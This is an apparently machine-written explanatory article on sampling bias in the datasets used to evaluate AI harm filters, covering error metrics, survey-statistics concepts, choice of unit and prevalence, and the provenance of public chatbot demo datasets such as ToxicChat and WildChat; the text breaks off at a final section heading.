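# Sampling bias in the datasets used to test AI harm filters

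## Harm filters, their scores, and the survey terms needed to judge them

A harm filter is a classifier that labels a message or conversation harmful or harmless under a written policy. Papers also call harm filters guard models, guardrails or moderation classifiers. Companies that run chatbots place these filters around the language model to stop harmful requests and replies. Testers measure how well a filter works by running it on conversations that are already labeled and counting its mistakes.

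Those counts describe the test conversations, but the people who run the filter want to know about deployed traffic, the conversations that reach the filter in a working product during a stated period. Test conversations are rarely a random sample of that traffic. Statisticians have studied this problem since the early twentieth century in survey methodology, the branch of statistics concerned with learning about a whole population from a part of it. Most of the vocabulary in this section comes from that field.

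### What a filter takes in and puts out

OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes a typical harm filter. An application sends text or an image, and the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, a yes-or-no mark for each category, and one overall flag. For a frame from a war film, the guide shows a score of 0.86 for violence, which the service marks as a violation, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals and to decide for themselves what happens to a flagged message.

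Some filters also take the policy as an input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that label content under whatever policy the user supplies. Such a filter can therefore correctly label the same message harmful in one product and harmless in another.

A threshold is the score at which a filter starts to flag messages. Lowering it catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for prompts in Bangla, sets the threshold for refusing a prompt at 0.43 and offers a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more. The developers chose 0.43 from results on 348 prompts, so the make-up of that small set had shaped the filter's behaviour before any test began. Other filters do not show a threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) explains that a filter built on a language model usually just answers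 "safe" or "unsafe", so testers have to recover a score from the probability that the model gave to the first word of its answer.

An input filter reads the user's message, an output filter reads the model's reply, and some filters read the whole exchange. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that an input filter has no access to the model's reply. Their filter scores the reply piece by piece as the model produces it. It uses the user's message as context, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise describes a system that judges each reply in the context of the full conversation, and reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

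A filter's position matters for testing because the correct label depends on it. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but a reply that declines to give them is safe. A test set with labels only for users' messages can't be used to estimate how well an output filter will perform.

### Counting the errors

Suppose testers run a filter on 1,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. The share of harmful conversations, here 10%, is the prevalence.

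| | Filter flags | Filter does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the filter flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. (Some papers give the false-negative rate instead, which is the remaining 20%.) The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the filter flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

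F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

Papers often rank filters by F1, but the formula leaves out the 855 harmless conversations that the filter correctly let pass. F1 also depends on precision, which falls as harmful conversations become rarer. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that scores filters by F1, is therefore generous in taking a high F1 to mean that a filter blocks unsafe content and lets safe content through. *TWGuard* reports the false-positive rate separately because, in its developers' deployment experience, false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs. Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, so they are unaffected by the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations, though they still depend on which conversations of each kind the testers collected.

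The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, shows how much the test set can matter. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching modes works much like moving a threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from a public demo, the largest version had an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, strict mode scored higher, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The team's headline average of 90.0 over seven English test sets of prompts uses the better mode for each set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86. An operator who has to pick one mode for all traffic should expect a score closer to 86, if the seven sets resemble that traffic.

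### The survey terms, in one example

Test conversations usually come from public demos, red-teamers, or synthetic generation. Public demos are free chatbots whose operators record what visitors type and release some of it to researchers. Red-teamers are people a developer pays or invites to make a model misbehave, and their attempts become test items. In synthetic generation, a language model writes the examples, often from a list of harm categories and a few seed prompts.

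Suppose a company runs a homework helper for schools and wants to know its filter's false-positive rate for March, when the filter processed two million conversations. Those conversations are the target population, the full set about which the company wants to make a claim. The company's engineers can draw only from the server log, so the log is their sampling frame, the list or stream from which the data could have come. Some schools have opted out of storage, so their conversations never enter the log. If pupils at those schools ask different things from other pupils, the estimate will be off. Survey statisticians call this coverage error.

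The engineers use a random-number generator to pick one in every 1,000 English conversations in the log and one in every 100 Spanish ones. This is a probability sample of the log, because every conversation in it had a known chance above zero of selection. Spanish conversations are over-represented by a known amount, so the engineers correct for this by giving each conversation a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. An English conversation counts for 1,000 and a Spanish one for 100. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, set out the standard estimator built on these weights, which is correct on average over repeated draws. This guarantee comes from the procedure, as *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* stresses, so it holds even if nobody knows anything about the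 log's contents.

Suppose the company skips the random draw and adds a button that lets pupils donate a conversation for research. This is self-selection, because users choose whether their conversations enter the dataset, and that choice may depend on what they asked or how the filter responded. For example, a pupil whose innocent chemistry question the filter blocked has a reason to press the button. The donated conversations are a nonprobability sample, since nobody knows each conversation's chance of being included.

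Analysts can still weight such a sample, but they can't derive the weights from the sampling design. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence*, which compares surveys based on the two kinds of sample, describe the usual approach, calibration weighting, which adjusts the weights until the sample's totals match known population totals. In its simplest form, post-stratification, analysts divide the data into groups and weight each group to its known share of the target population. Very unequal weights make an estimate noisier. The effective sample size measures this loss as the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate.

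Researchers can use mathematical theory to calculate how far off an estimate from a probability sample is likely to be. With a nonprobability sample, Cornesse and colleagues write, accuracy depends on untested assumptions about how the sample differs from the rest of the population.

### Sampling error, selection bias and measurement error

If the homework filter's true false-positive rate is 5%, a simple random sample of 900 harmless conversations will usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of that, and a sample of 90,000 will usually give one within about 0.14 points. This chance variation is called sampling error, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

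Now suppose the conversations are donated, and a pupil is twice as likely to donate a harmless conversation if the filter flagged it. The expected share of flagged conversations among the harmless donations is then 0.10 / 1.05, or about 9.5%, instead of the true 5%. With 900 donations, the company would report 9.5%, give or take 1.9 points. With 90,000, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, making the company more confident in a figure that is nearly twice the true rate. The difference between 9.5% and 5% is selection bias, which further donations will not remove.

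Kawano and colleagues ran much the same exercise on real chat data. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants rated 68,371 replies from language models, so the true average rating was known. They drew samples in which replies that participants had not chosen were about twice as likely to appear as those they had chosen, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The correlation between a reply's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03. Even so, the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less often than they should have. Adding a language model's predicted ratings, a popular way to supplement a small number of human labels, did not correct the estimates. The researchers introduced the bias deliberately, at a size typical of online opt-in survey panels, so the exercise shows how the bias affects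 estimates but not how large it is in any test set for filters.

Measurement error is a separate problem, in which a conversation belongs in the sample but has the wrong label. In the table of 1,000 conversations, annotators might mistakenly mark 2% of the harmless ones, 18 conversations, as harmful. If the filter flags those at the usual 5% rate, it flags about one of them. Measured recall is then 81 of 118, or 69%, although the filter's true recall is still 80%. Because there are many more harmless conversations than harmful ones, a small rate of labeling mistakes among the harmless ones can greatly distort a score computed on the harmful ones.

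This can happen with real labels. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) had four researchers label a trial set of 720 messages. The annotators agreed 96.11% of the time, but only 7.22% of the messages were toxic, so the rate of disagreement was more than half the rate of toxicity. Lin and colleagues then discussed and settled conflicting labels, which helps, but discussion cannot catch a mistake that all the annotators share. A label made under a different policy causes the same problem, even if it was right under that policy. Weighting corrects neither problem. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for reducing selection bias work only if the recorded answers are accurate.

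### When a nonprobability sample can stand for a population

Most data for testing filters is nonprobability data, so it would be useful to know when such data is good enough. *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter, Keeter and Stuart, 2017) gives three conditions: exchangeability, positivity and composition. It draws them from causal inference, the study of cause and effect where no experiment is possible. Comparing patients who chose a treatment with patients who did not poses much the same difficulty as comparing people who chose to answer a survey with people who did not.

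Exchangeability means that, among units with the same recorded characteristics, those in the sample are like those outside it in whatever the study measures. For example, if the harmless Spanish chemistry questions put to the homework helper are exchangeable, the filter should flag those in the dataset as often as those outside it. The donation button breaks this condition because the flag itself prompted the donation. A demo would also break it if visitors typed chemistry questions to see what the filter would do, that motive affected their phrasing, and nobody recorded the motive.

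Positivity means that the sample includes every kind of unit with distinct results. If a kind of conversation occurs in the target population but not in a filter's test dataset, it is an empty group, and no weight can represent it. Lenin and colleagues describe a case close to this. A filter that waits for a long run of high scores before it flags a reply cannot catch a harmful reply of one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a filter can still do well on benchmarks, because very short harmful replies are rare in most test sets and missing them barely changes the overall F1. If a test set had none of these replies, reweighting could not reveal the defect.

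Composition means that the mix of characteristics in the sample matches the mix in the population, or that analysts can weight the sample to make it match. If 40% of the test conversations are about chemistry but only 4% of the traffic is, composition fails until analysts weight the data. Composition is the easiest of the three to repair, provided that chemistry's share of the traffic is known.

A survey of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election, described in the talk slides *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017), shows how far adjustment can correct an unrepresentative sample. The respondents were 93% male, and only 1% were 65 or older. But with 345,000 respondents, that 1% was still about 3,400 people, enough to give more weight in the estimate. The survey had also recorded party identification, which predicts votes very well, and a 2008 exit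 poll supplied the makeup of the population. The adjusted estimate was closer to the national result than the average of the ordinary polls.

The Xbox survey had an advantage, because few outcomes have a predictor as good as party is for voting. *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, a doctoral dissertation, estimated how much each condition contributed to the bias in ten parallel online surveys, using six measures of civic engagement and a large government survey for comparison. A large majority of the bias came from a lack of exchangeability, because participants differed in civic engagement from other people of the same age, sex, race, education and region. Weighting on those characteristics could not remove the difference. Civic engagement may be a hard case, because people who volunteer for surveys probably volunteer for other things too. But people who seek out a demo to probe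 its limits, or take paid work attacking a model, are also unusual in ways directly related to what the filter has to judge.

Exchangeability is also the hardest condition to check. A tester with access to the product's logs can list the kinds of conversation that occur, look for empty groups and compare the shares. These checks don't show whether the filter does equally well on conversations of the same kind inside and outside the dataset. Kawano and colleagues point out that the labelled sample alone isn't enough to determine this. The tester needs labels on some conversations that the original selection left out.

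## Stating which traffic the filter is meant to handle

A harm filter's score can vary widely between test sets. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares 21 models on six sets of labeled prompts. The F1 score of one model, OpenAI's moderation tool, ranges from 9.6 to 79.0 across those sets.

| Test set | Prompts | Share harmful | Weight in the average | F1 of OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
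| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 13% | 41% | 25.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 | 46% | 25% | 12.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 24% | 79.0 |
| Aegis | 359 | 65% | 5% | 31.9 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 100% | 3% | 9.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | 1% | 63.0 |

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same six scores the year before, along with the counts of harmful and harmless prompts. The scores therefore describe the tool as it was in 2024.

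Liu and colleagues average the six scores, weighting each set by its number of prompts, and get 35.3. ToxicChat's large test set gets 41% of the weight, while SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts, gets 1%. No product is likely to receive traffic in those proportions. Even if one did, 35.3 would not be the tool's F1 on that traffic, because F1 is a ratio and the F1 of a mixture isn't the average of the F1s of its parts.

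The weights can also change which filter scores higher. When the test sets are weighted by size, GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step scores 78.0 and the smallest GuardReasoner model scores 77.7. When they are weighted equally, GPT-4o scores 83.7 and the GuardReasoner model scores 85.8. Equal weights are no better justified as a description of real traffic, since they assume that each test set represents a sixth of it.

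*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how often that category occurs in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful ones. After weighting, the expected failures are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries, so a twofold gap becomes a sixfold one. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of chats from a free public chatbot, so the results describe that chatbot's users, and a bank's customer-service bot would need its own figures.

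### Why the six scores differ

Differing harm policies account for part of the spread. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built both a filter and its test set. OpenAI labeled the set's web text and model-written text using its own five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Markov and colleagues call it unsurprising that their filter does best on data labeled with those categories.

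HarmBench, by contrast, includes requests for copyrighted text, and about a third of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest concern privacy, copyright or misinformation. None of these topics is among the five headings. When the tool lets such a prompt through, it is following its own policy, but the test counts this as a miss.

A filter's score can also depend on the type of prompt, even when the policy stays the same. Rao and colleagues split WildGuardTest, which has a single policy, into direct requests and adversarial ones, which disguise the request, for example by putting it in a story. OpenAI's tool had an F1 of 16.3 on the direct prompts and 6.8 on the adversarial ones. Meta's Llama Guard filter had 70.5 and 32.6.

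The share of harmful prompts also matters. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain no harmless prompts, so a filter cannot make a false positive on them. Precision is then always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

Recall works out to about 5% on HarmBench and 46% on SimpleSafetyTests. A filter that flagged every message would get a perfect score of 100 on both.

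### The choices that define a target population

Before choosing among such scores, an operator has to say which traffic the claim is about by specifying the product, user group, language, period, policy and unit. For the homework helper, with the message as the unit, a full statement might read "messages that pupils aged 11 to 16 typed in English into the homework helper in March, judged under the second version of our harm policy."

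The product a filter is used in affects even the length and format of the text it handles. Markov and colleagues found that items in OpenAI's production traffic were usually much longer than those in public datasets, and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Public datasets mostly held short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. Classifiers the team trained on public data did poorly on production traffic.

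The user group can change while the product stays the same. If the company starts selling the homework helper to nursing colleges, questions about drug doses will become common, and last year's false-positive rate may no longer hold.

Many claims about filters rest on evidence from fewer languages than their wording suggests. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that more than 99% of ToxicChat is in English, and Markov and colleagues write that they had not yet rigorously evaluated their tool on languages other than English. A score from either source gives little support to a claim about the homework helper's Spanish conversations.

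Traffic changes over time, so the claim should state the period it covers. Lin and colleagues drew their messages from two weeks in the spring of 2023. Six new kinds of threat appeared in production for the filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), and three of them had no public benchmark. Its developers built new test sets from production traffic, but added some harmless cases where the traffic contained too few. Those sets can test the filter on the new threats, but their ratio of harmful to harmless cases partly reflects the developers' choices.

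A statement of which traffic the filter is meant to handle must specify the policy, because a new policy can flip the correct label of the same item, as it does for images in the benchmark *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026). A company that tightens its policy in June therefore has to relabel its March sample before using it again.

These choices determine which traffic the claim covers, whether or not the company's log contains all of it. Some tests, such as searches for a filter's worst failures, also differ from ordinary traffic for good reason.

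### Choosing the unit

The unit is what the tester counts: messages, conversations, users or exposures. The choice of unit can change the result a great deal when a few users send most of the harmful messages.

Suppose that in one week 1,000 pupils hold 2,000 conversations with the homework helper and send 10,000 messages. Ten pupils send all 500 harmful messages. Nine of them send 10 each, each pupil in a single conversation, and the filter flags nine of each pupil's 10. The tenth pupil sends the other 410 over five conversations, in slang that the filter mostly misses. It flags 41 of them, with at least one in each conversation. The filter also wrongly flags 95 harmless messages, each from a different pupil among the other 990.

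In the table, a conversation or a pupil counts as harmful if any of the messages are harmful, and as flagged if the filter flags any of them.

| Unit | Total | Harmful | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Conversation | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Pupil | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 9.6% |

All three rows describe the same filter in the same week. If the filter is meant to alert a counselor to pupils who may need help, the last row is the relevant one, and it shows that the filter finds all ten, along with 95 pupils who did nothing wrong. If the filter is meant to block harmful messages, it misses three out of four. Message recall also depends heavily on one pupil, and would have been 90% had the tenth pupil been off sick. Because the 500 harmful messages come from only ten people, they give much less information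 about next month's recall than 500 messages from 500 people would.

Real traffic can be just as concentrated. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later, larger release of WildChat to study changes in people's chatbot use over time. The researchers identified users by hashed IP address, a code that stands in for an internet address. One cleaning step removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 of these addresses, an average of about 218 each. An address isn't always a single person, and the researchers treat their user-level results from WildChat with caution.

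In the homework example, prevalence is higher by message than by user. It can also be higher by user, if many people each send an occasional concerning message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but come from 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.03% and 0.15%.

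Messages and conversations can also need different labels. OpenAI points out that signals of risk may be spread across messages, so a conversation can be worrying even if no single message in it is. A tester who counts messages also has to say whether they come from users or the chatbot. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic, compared with 6.58% of the chatbot's replies.

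Counting exposures means counting each time somebody sees the content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) define prevalence on Pinterest as the share of views that went to violating content. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one. They also describe "user reach", the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item. A reply in a private chat usually has one reader, so counting exposures gives about the same result as counting messages. The two counts diverge when a product publishes its replies or shows them to a group.

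### Four meanings of "generalizes"

A developer who says a filter "generalizes" could be claiming that its recall, false-positive rate, precision, or rank among competing filters will be the same on new traffic, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

To support a claim about recall, a sample needs enough harmful conversations. If the filter catches some kinds of harmful conversation more often than others, those kinds must also appear in the same proportions as in the target traffic, or be weighted to match. When harm is rare, a simple random sample has to be large. At 0.1% prevalence, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 100 harmful ones. If the filter catches 90 of them, its estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

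Measuring the false-positive rate requires harmless conversations, which are usually plentiful. The same sample would contain 99,900 of them, enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within about 0.06 percentage points. The difficulty is getting the right mix, because an archive of recipes and holiday plans won't show how often the filter wrongly flags nurses or novelists.

Calculating precision requires both kinds of evidence and the prevalence of harmful conversations in the target traffic. An operator who already runs the filter can instead measure precision directly by labeling a random sample of the conversations it flags, but this sample provides no information about the harmful conversations the filter missed.

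A claim about ranking can be correct despite errors that would invalidate the other three claims. If a test set is so hard that every filter scores ten points too low, the best filter still comes first. The ranking fails when filters have different strengths and the test set favors some of them. For example, Rao and colleagues trained their filter with and without prompts from real users of public chatbots. Leaving those prompts out lowered F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8 to 60.5, but raised it on Aegis from 89.4 to 90.2 and on HarmBench from 98.9 to 100. A buyer choosing between the two versions would need to know which test set was closer to their own traffic.

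### How prevalence changes precision

Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and both stay fixed. Its precision is then

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

For 100,000 conversations, this gives:

| Prevalence | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
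| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 7.1% | 6,390 | 929 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The top row represents a balanced test set, such as the 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts in one of Rao and colleagues' comparisons. The middle row uses the prevalence in ToxicChat as a whole. The 13% in the earlier table is higher because that test set includes only human-labeled messages. In the bottom row, more than nine in ten flags are mistakes, even though the filter is no worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

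The share of traffic that counts as harmful depends partly on how much the policy covers. Markov and colleagues found some kind of undesired content in 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's production data, which would give this filter a precision of 76%. They found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so a filter for self-harm alone with the same error rates would have a precision of about 3%. When the team picked items partly because a model had scored them as likely or uncertain cases, about 40% were harmful. With the same error rates, precision on those items would be 98%, even though they came from the same traffic as the random sample.

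For rare harms, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for defenses against deceptive attacks. At 0.1% prevalence, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8% to 47%. Increasing recall from 90% to 100% instead would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. The paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences, because operators rarely know the exact one. Whether a precision is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. An 8% precision might be tolerable if a flag adds a helpline number to the reply, but not if it closes the user's account.

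The operator can't treat the filter's flag rate as the prevalence. In the bottom row, the filter flags 1,089 of 100,000 conversations, or 1.1%, which is eleven times the true prevalence. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat false positives as the main threat to their estimates for rare violations. They measure the labeler's error rates by sending a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers, because a validation set chosen for convenience can give inaccurate rates.

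A change in prevalence can reverse the ranking of two filters even if their recall and false-positive rates stay the same. For example, a more cautious filter than the one above might have a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 50% prevalence, the first filter has the higher F1 score, 0.94 to 0.82. At 0.1% prevalence, the cautious filter has the higher score, 0.52 to 0.15.

### Why recall and the false-positive rate also move

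Treating a filter's error rates as fixed is a simplification, because its overall recall is an average of its recall on each kind of harmful conversation, weighted by that kind's share of all harmful conversations. OpenAI's tool caught 46% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and 5% of those in HarmBench. If nine-tenths of a product's harmful messages were like the first set and one-tenth like the second, the tool would catch about 42% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would catch about 9%.

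The two sets differ in policy as well as content, but recall can vary just as much under a single policy. Within ToxicChat, where the same team set all the labels, Lin and colleagues found that an older classifier, ToxDectRoberta, caught 22.4% of toxic messages overall but only 8.1% of jailbreaks, messages that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. If jailbreaks became a larger share of toxic traffic, the classifier's recall would fall. The mix often changes when prevalence rises, since the extra harmful messages may come from new users or a new trick. An operator who updates only the prevalence in the precision formula can therefore still miscalculate precision.

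The false-positive rate is also an average over kinds of harmless conversation, weighted by how common each kind is. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which preceded *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that one system flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems. If 5% of a product's harmless traffic resembled the GPQA questions and the rest resembled the MMLU questions, the false-positive rate would be 2.7%. In a tool for chemists where the split was even, it would be nearly 14%.

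*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a similar problem with classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics. Even the classifiers included as references blocked 9 to 18 of 70 such requests (13% to 26%). The paper states that these sets were not meant to estimate rates in natural traffic.

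Developers often collect hard cases on purpose, because easy ones reveal few mistakes. OpenAI says it chose the conversations in its mental-health tests because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and that the resulting error rates don't represent average production traffic. A false-positive rate measured on deliberately hard cases will usually be higher than the rate for a general chatbot, while one measured on everyday small talk will be lower than the rate for a product used by chemists or nurses. To estimate the rate for a particular product, the operator needs separate rates for easy and hard cases, and the share of each in that product's traffic.

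## Checking data from public demos: who used them and for what

Many tests of harm filters use conversations from public demos that researchers opened in 2023. Visitors' reasons for coming affected what they typed. Before relying on such data, a tester should find out who could use the demo, why visitors came, what they knew about publication, what the publishers removed, and how many people wrote the messages.

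Three of these datasets are used especially often. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 language models, including an open model called Vicuna. ToxicChat's messages come from the Vicuna demo. WildChat's conversations come from two free chatbots run by its creators, one using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4.

| | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
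|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| Size | 10,166 first messages | 1 million conversations | 1.04 million conversations |
| IP addresses | Anonymous | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Languages | Over 99% English | 154 languages | 53% English |

ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both draw on the Vicuna demo, and their collection periods overlap, so they are not independent tests of a filter.

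### Old conversations in recent tests

Developers still use these datasets, although the models behind them are long out of date. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on a new filter, reports results on ToxicChat, but one of its comparisons on adversarial prompts includes only 89 ToxicChat examples. So few are available because Lin and colleagues marked 1.8% of ToxicChat's messages as jailbreaks, or about 90 in the half they set aside for testing. If a filter catches 80 of 89 jailbreaks, its recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, even if a different person wrote each one.

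*CourtGuard* (2026) describes ToxicChat as testing filters on "messy real-world conversations". The messages are real, but ToxicChat covers only the first exchange of each conversation. If a user started with small talk and made a harmful request in the third message, the dataset contains only the small talk.

Using only first messages also changes the balance of topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) covers 37,845 conversations that a later release of WildChat labels as coming from Australia. Conversations about health and self-care averaged 3.13 turns, while translations averaged 1.35. A filter that checks every message would therefore process, on average, more than twice as many messages from a health conversation as from a translation, but a dataset of first messages includes only one from each.

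Newer data is available, but it also dates quickly. *sharetrawl*, a collection of publicly shared chats, estimates that public datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months. The latest WildChat release it mentions ends in July 2025, 14 months before *sharetrawl*'s own update in September 2026.

### Who could reach the chatbot, and why they came

Anyone could use Zheng and colleagues' website without paying or registering. One part, Chatbot Arena, let users compare replies from two models, and the team regularly published rankings to keep people interested. The team writes that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The team also sorted messages from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by topic. Five groups were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe subjects.

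Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag both users' messages and models' replies. The share of conversations with a flagged user message varied between models on the site.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
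| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |

Two of the site's three chat modes let users pick a model, so people who wanted sexual stories may have moved to one that would write them. The figure for Vicuna-33B could also come from a few users who kept trying, since the counts include repeated prompts. In either case, a company can't assume its own chatbot will receive harmful requests at the demo's average rate.

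WildChat's chatbots ran on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers publish and try out AI demos. The Allen Institute for AI warns on the dataset's website that the chatbots mostly attracted developers and other people connected to the IT sector. Visitors could use GPT-4 for free when OpenAI charged for it in ChatGPT, and they could do so from countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, such as Russia and China. This may help explain why about 22% of WildChat's users had IP addresses in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. After English, the most common languages were Chinese (13% of turns) and Russian (12%).

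Technical users don't necessarily ask technical questions. WildChat classified the opening messages of English conversations and found that about 62% asked for help with writing, including fiction. Another 14% asked for analysis or explanation, 6% for facts and 6% for mathematics. Only 7% asked for code, though a tester who knew just that the users were developers might have expected far more.

An IP address also doesn't reliably show where a user lives. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations that Ma and colleagues studied, far more than the share of Australians who speak it. A few heavy users could explain the difference, and so could people in Iran connecting through an Australian server.

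### What users knew about publication

Self-selection can raise or lower the share of harmful conversations in a demo. The Allen Institute for AI expects that anonymity encouraged some WildChat users to have conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) add that people who wanted erotic stories or jailbreaks had a practical reason to use WildChat, because they could get them without risking an OpenAI ban on their own IP address.

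People have a reason to hold back when their conversations may be published. The Vicuna demo carried a notice that the service collected users' dialogue and could distribute it under an open license. WildChat's users had to accept a data-sharing agreement before they could type anything. Someone worried about a suicidal friend or an abusive partner might ask elsewhere.

Many users shared private details anyway. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a detector for personal information on a sample of WildChat and found some in more than 70% of queries, even though the dataset's creators had already tried to remove it. That figure overstates the privacy loss because the detector also counts the names of organizations and fictional characters. In a separate check with GPT-4, almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic such as sexual preferences or drug use. The agreement therefore didn't deter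 everyone, but we can't tell from these results how many people read it and left.

Conversations written before anyone asked to publish them avoid part of this problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories. Participants had typed most of their messages before the request, so it couldn't have influenced those messages, but it could still affect who took part. All the participants came from a website for paid online tasks.

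Another source, ShareGPT, consists of conversations that ChatGPT users decided to share. WildChat's creators ran OpenAI's moderation tool on user messages from all three sources:

| Source | When users accepted publication | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Before the conversation | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Before the conversation | 3.08% |
| ShareGPT | When they chose a conversation to share | 0.16% |

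(The 10.46% given earlier for WildChat is higher because it counts messages flagged by either of two classifiers.)

People may avoid sharing conversations that might embarrass them, which would explain the low figure for ShareGPT. ShareGPT users also knew how a conversation had gone before they shared it, as the pupils with the donation button did. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure comes from only 1,000 examples, so it has a margin of error of about one percentage point, or more if some examples came from the same user. The services also differed in their models, audiences and dates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of consent.

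The tool's flags are also an incomplete measure of harm. When Lin and colleagues tested it on ToxicChat, it caught only 11.7% of toxic messages. Its flags in the demo data are mostly for sexual content, which accounts for 88.5% of flagged user messages in WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% of flagged conversations contain sexual content and 1.6% contain content about self-harm.

Recall on such data mainly measures how well a filter detects sexual messages. Suppose a filter catches 95% of sexual messages and 40% of other harmful ones. Its recall would be 89% with WildChat's proportions, but 51% on a school product where only a fifth of the harmful messages were sexual.

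Self-selection probably affects some topics differently from others. Free, anonymous access is likely to increase requests for erotica, while the prospect of publication is likely to reduce messages about personal crises. An operator therefore can't correct the rates of harm in a demo's data by scaling them all by the same factor.

### What publishers and testers removed

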